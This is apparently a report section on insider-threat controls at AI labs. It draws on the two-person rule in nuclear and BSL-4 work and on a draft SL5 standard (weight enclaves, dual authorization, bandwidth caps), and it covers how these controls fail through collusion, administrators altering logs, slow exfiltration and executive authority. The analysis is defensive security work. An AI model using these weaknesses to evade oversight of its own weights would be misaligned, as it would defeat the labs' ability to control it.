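Separation of duties means dividing a task so that no one person controls all of it. In accounting, for example, the clerk who approves a payment should not also issue the check. An AI lab could require a colleague to approve each change to training code, and have one team build a safeguard while another tests it. This makes sabotage harder to hide, but it does not help when one job gives an insider everything they need, as when an engineer leaks design documents they are allowed to read.

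Logging may discourage theft, and a reviewer who reads the logs may stop a slow thief partway, but logging doesn't block anything by itself. Linwei Ding uploaded Google's files for about a year. According to his indictment, he first pasted the material into a notes program and converted it to PDFs, which helped him avoid immediate detection. A faster thief could finish before anyone looked at the logs.

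### The two-person rule in nuclear work

The US military requires at least two authorized people to be present whenever anyone has access to a nuclear weapon. Both must know the task well enough to recognize an incorrect or unauthorized step. In a missile control center, two officers must turn their launch switches at the same time, and the switches are too far apart for one person to reach both.

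The two-person rule makes it very hard for one person to steal, damage or launch a weapon, but it works less well when partners stop checking each other. In August 2007, airmen in North Dakota mistakenly loaded six nuclear-armed missiles onto a bomber, which flew them to Louisiana. Several people should have checked the missiles for warheads, yet nobody noticed the error for about 36 hours. The airmen were careless, but an insider could exploit colleagues who assume that someone else has checked.

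### The objections of pathogen researchers

After prosecutors named Bruce Ivins, US biologists debated a similar rule for maximum-containment (Biosafety Level 4) laboratories. The directors of all the major US laboratories at this level met in 2008 and opposed it. LeDuc, Holbrook and colleagues (2009) explain the directors' reasons in *Potential Impact of a 2-Person Security Rule on BioSafety Level 4*.

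Their main concern was safety. Several people usually work near each other in these laboratories and could notice something suspicious, so the rule would matter mostly in the evenings, at weekends and when one person finished early. Someone would then have to enter or stay only to watch, at an unnecessary risk of infection, and the person working might hurry because a colleague was waiting. Joan Nichols of the Galveston National Laboratory made the same point in The Scientist's *How to fix biosecurity?*, saying that the rule "causes more problems than it answers".

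The directors did want two people present for some work, such as handling monkeys, moving heavy objects and training new staff. For security, they preferred cameras, which people outside can monitor, and freezers that record who takes a sample.

Another objection concerned resources. At a public meeting that NSABB held in April 2009, people whose institutions already used some version of the rule said it required a lot of them, and others said small laboratories would struggle to find the staff. Keeping one extra person in a room around the clock takes more than four full-time employees.

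The second person may also be unable to judge what the first is doing. An observer might not know which of two identical tubes holds the virus, or whether a colleague has taken more than the experiment needs. The military can train many people in a fixed procedure, but only one or two people may fully understand a new experiment.

*Oversight Without Obstruction* (Manuel, 2008) reported that Richard Ebright of Rutgers University, unlike some biologists, supported the rule. He wanted two people present whenever anyone handled a virus, full video surveillance, and unannounced inspections. According to The Scientist, the Southern Research Institute, which worked at a lower level of containment, already combined a two-person rule with guards and cameras. One of its two laboratories had only about 30 staff, so the rule was at least possible for a small institution.

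European specialists took a middle position in *European Perspective of 2-Person Rule for Biosafety Level 4 Laboratories* (Ippolito, Nisii et al., 2009). They agreed that a fixed rule was wrong and proposed that laboratories assess the risk of each activity before deciding whether it needs two people. But they thought video could do little to ensure that staff handle pathogens properly. This weakens the American case for cameras, because someone watching a screen has at least as much trouble judging an experiment as someone in the room.

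A later review, *Biosafety Level-4 Laboratories in Europe*, cited this opposition when it criticized authorities for not always basing safety rules on documented evidence that the rules work. The critics had little such evidence either. LeDuc and colleagues relied on general research into human error and did not compare accidents in laboratories with and without the rule. The directors also had a financial reason to oppose the rule, since they would have had to pay for it. Still, their safety argument is convincing where an observer has no other reason to enter. It hardly applies to an AI lab, where a second person in a server room faces no risk of infection from the work.

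### Isolated systems and two approvals for model weights

The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues applies the two-person rule to AI labs. Under dual authorization, two people must approve sensitive operations, especially those involving protected models or the keys that encrypt them. For operations on weights, at least one of the two must hold the draft's highest vetting level. A lab could enforce dual authorization by splitting a cryptographic key so that neither person can use it alone.

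The draft also requires two authorized people to be present at all times in the rooms that house the protected network. Dual authorization limits the commands one person can give a computer, and having a second person in the room makes it harder to physically tamper with the machine.

The weights would stay on isolated groups of computers called Weight Enclaves, inside a network with no outside connections. These computers would run only code that the lab had tested and cryptographically signed, and nobody could write and run new code on them interactively.

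Hardware would also limit how fast data could leave an enclave. The draft lets each lab choose the limit. Copying out a one-terabyte model would take about 93 days at one megabit per second, but less than a day at 100 megabits per second. A strict limit works even if nobody notices the theft, but only if the model is much larger than the data that staff legitimately need to send out. Larger transfers would require encrypted drives, which someone could try to carry away.

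Copying weights is only one of the harms an insider could cause, and the others need different limits.

| Harm | Most useful limits | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Copying weights | Isolated computers, slow connections, two approvals | Theft by two people working together |
| Sabotaging training | Review of code and data by a second person | Changes that look like honest mistakes |
| Weakening safeguards | Separate teams to build, test and approve them | A leader's order to release the model anyway |
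| Misusing an unreleased model | Fewer users and a log of their requests | Harmful requests that resemble permitted research |
| Passing on methods or plans | Access only to the documents a job requires | Leaks from memory or conversation |

### What two believers or an administrator could still do

The two-person rule fails if both people want to do harm. If the hypothetical lab's two insiders are placed at random, the chance that both are among the 100 people with access is about 1 in 2,500. The chance is probably higher for ideological insiders, because people who share an unusual cause tend to meet, may recommend each other for jobs, and can recruit a colleague.

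The draft includes advice from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology to consider rotating these duties, which makes collusion harder. Suppose two of the 100 people with access are working together. If the lab assigns permanent partners at random, they have a 1 in 99 chance of being paired, but once paired they can act on any day. If it instead makes ten random pairings a day, they have about an even chance of working together at least once within a year. Rotation therefore helps much more against a theft that takes many shifts than against one that takes an hour.

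Administrators pose a different problem because they run the controls. Someone who manages accounts might create a false second approver or delete the log of their own actions. Edward Snowden, a contract systems administrator at the National Security Agency, gave journalists many secret documents in 2013 because he believed the agency's surveillance was wrong. The agency's director then announced a two-person rule for administrators.

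Biodefense laboratories have the same weakness. The Defense Science Board (2009), which advises the Pentagon, named insiders as the biggest security problem at the military's biological laboratories. Palk (2009) reported in the Frederick News-Post that the board's first recommendation was a security review of the computers that control access and air systems at the Army institute where Ivins had worked. The board warned that someone could secretly connect these computers to a network and let an outsider control them.

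An AI lab could require two people from different teams to approve any change to its controls, and send copies of its logs to a system that administrators cannot alter. Someone has to run that system too, so the aim is to prevent any single team from changing both the controls and the record of the change.

Limits on access do even less to protect ideas. A connection so slow that a terabyte of weights would take three months to copy could still send a 100-kilobyte description of a new training method in less than a second. An employee could also memorize the main points, as the spy Ana Montes did with intelligence documents. Anyone can already use the methods that labs have published. A lab could publish less from now on, but outside researchers would then have less chance to find its mistakes.

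The controls also slow ordinary work. A researcher studying a model's weights would have to wait for testing and approval before running new code on them. Thiergart and colleagues concede that their rules might make it impossible to train a model across several distant sites. If approvals take too long, busy staff may start approving requests without reading them. Two-person rules can also be dangerous in an emergency, so a lab could let any one authorized person shut a system down but require two to restart it.

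### Founders and executives

Leaders may hold the same beliefs that a lab worries about in its staff. In his book *Life 3.0* (2017), the physicist Max Tegmark recalls Google co-founder Larry Page arguing at a party that digital life is the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution. This is one guest's memory of a conversation, and Page reportedly expected a good outcome, which is different from wanting humanity to end. But a security interviewer might ask a junior applicant to explain the same view, while a founder can decide what interviewers ask.

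The draft SL5 standard's vetting levels cover executives in principle, but the standard has no special rules for them. It also lets a lab's own chief security officer certify that the lab's secure facilities meet the standard, and leaves open how much assurance this provides. At most companies, the chief executive can replace that officer.

The US nuclear system has a similar gap. The two-person rule applies to the crews who handle and launch the weapons, but the President can order their use without anyone else's approval and does not have to be certified under any reliability program. In 1973 Major Harold Hering, who was training as a missile officer, asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The Air Force removed him from the course and later discharged him.

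A chief executive has no need to copy weights personally, so the lab can easily deny them that access. It can also require the board's consent to change the rules on access. For the most sensitive operations, one of the two approvers could be someone the chief executive cannot dismiss. NSABB noted that students and researchers may be reluctant to report senior colleagues, and advised institutions to make clear in advance whom they should tell. At an AI lab, that person should be outside the chief executive's control.

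None of this stops a leader who uses ordinary authority. An executive can decide to publish the weights or shorten a safety test, and employees will carry out the decision as part of their jobs. A board can overrule or dismiss the executive, but this may be hard in practice. When OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman in November 2023, nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and he returned within days. This shows how much power a popular chief executive can have over the board that is supposed to supervise him, although that dispute was not about a plot to cause harm.

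### Mistakes and dissent compared with screening

Limits on access also affect innocent people, but usually less severely than screening does. The screen at the hypothetical lab put about 250 innocent people under suspicion. Restricting the weights to 100 people leaves the other 4,900 employees without access but doesn't put them under suspicion. Someone who needs a file they cannot open loses a few hours asking for permission. However, limits can do as much harm as screening if managers take access away mainly from their critics.

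Access limits can still discourage people from speaking up. An employee who suspects that the company misreported a safety test may need to read the original results, but may hesitate if security staff will see that they opened the file. Strict secrecy can also leave each person knowing too little to recognize a problem or explain it to others.

Some evidence suggests that people read less when they think someone is watching. The legal scholar Jon Penney found in 2016 that visits to Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related topics fell after Snowden revealed the extent of government surveillance. Those readers were members of the public. An employee may react less strongly, because they already expect their employer to keep records, or more strongly, because their employer can dismiss them.

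The National Research Council considered a culture of trust and responsibility the best protection against the misuse of pathogens, according to *Securing biological select agents and toxins will require developing a culture of trust* (2009). Close monitoring could damage that trust, especially if staff do not know what the lab records or who reads the records. An AI lab could log in detail what people do with weights, training code and safeguards without reading their private messages. It could also give safety staff on different teams access to each other's test results, and bar managers from searching the logs to find out who complained.
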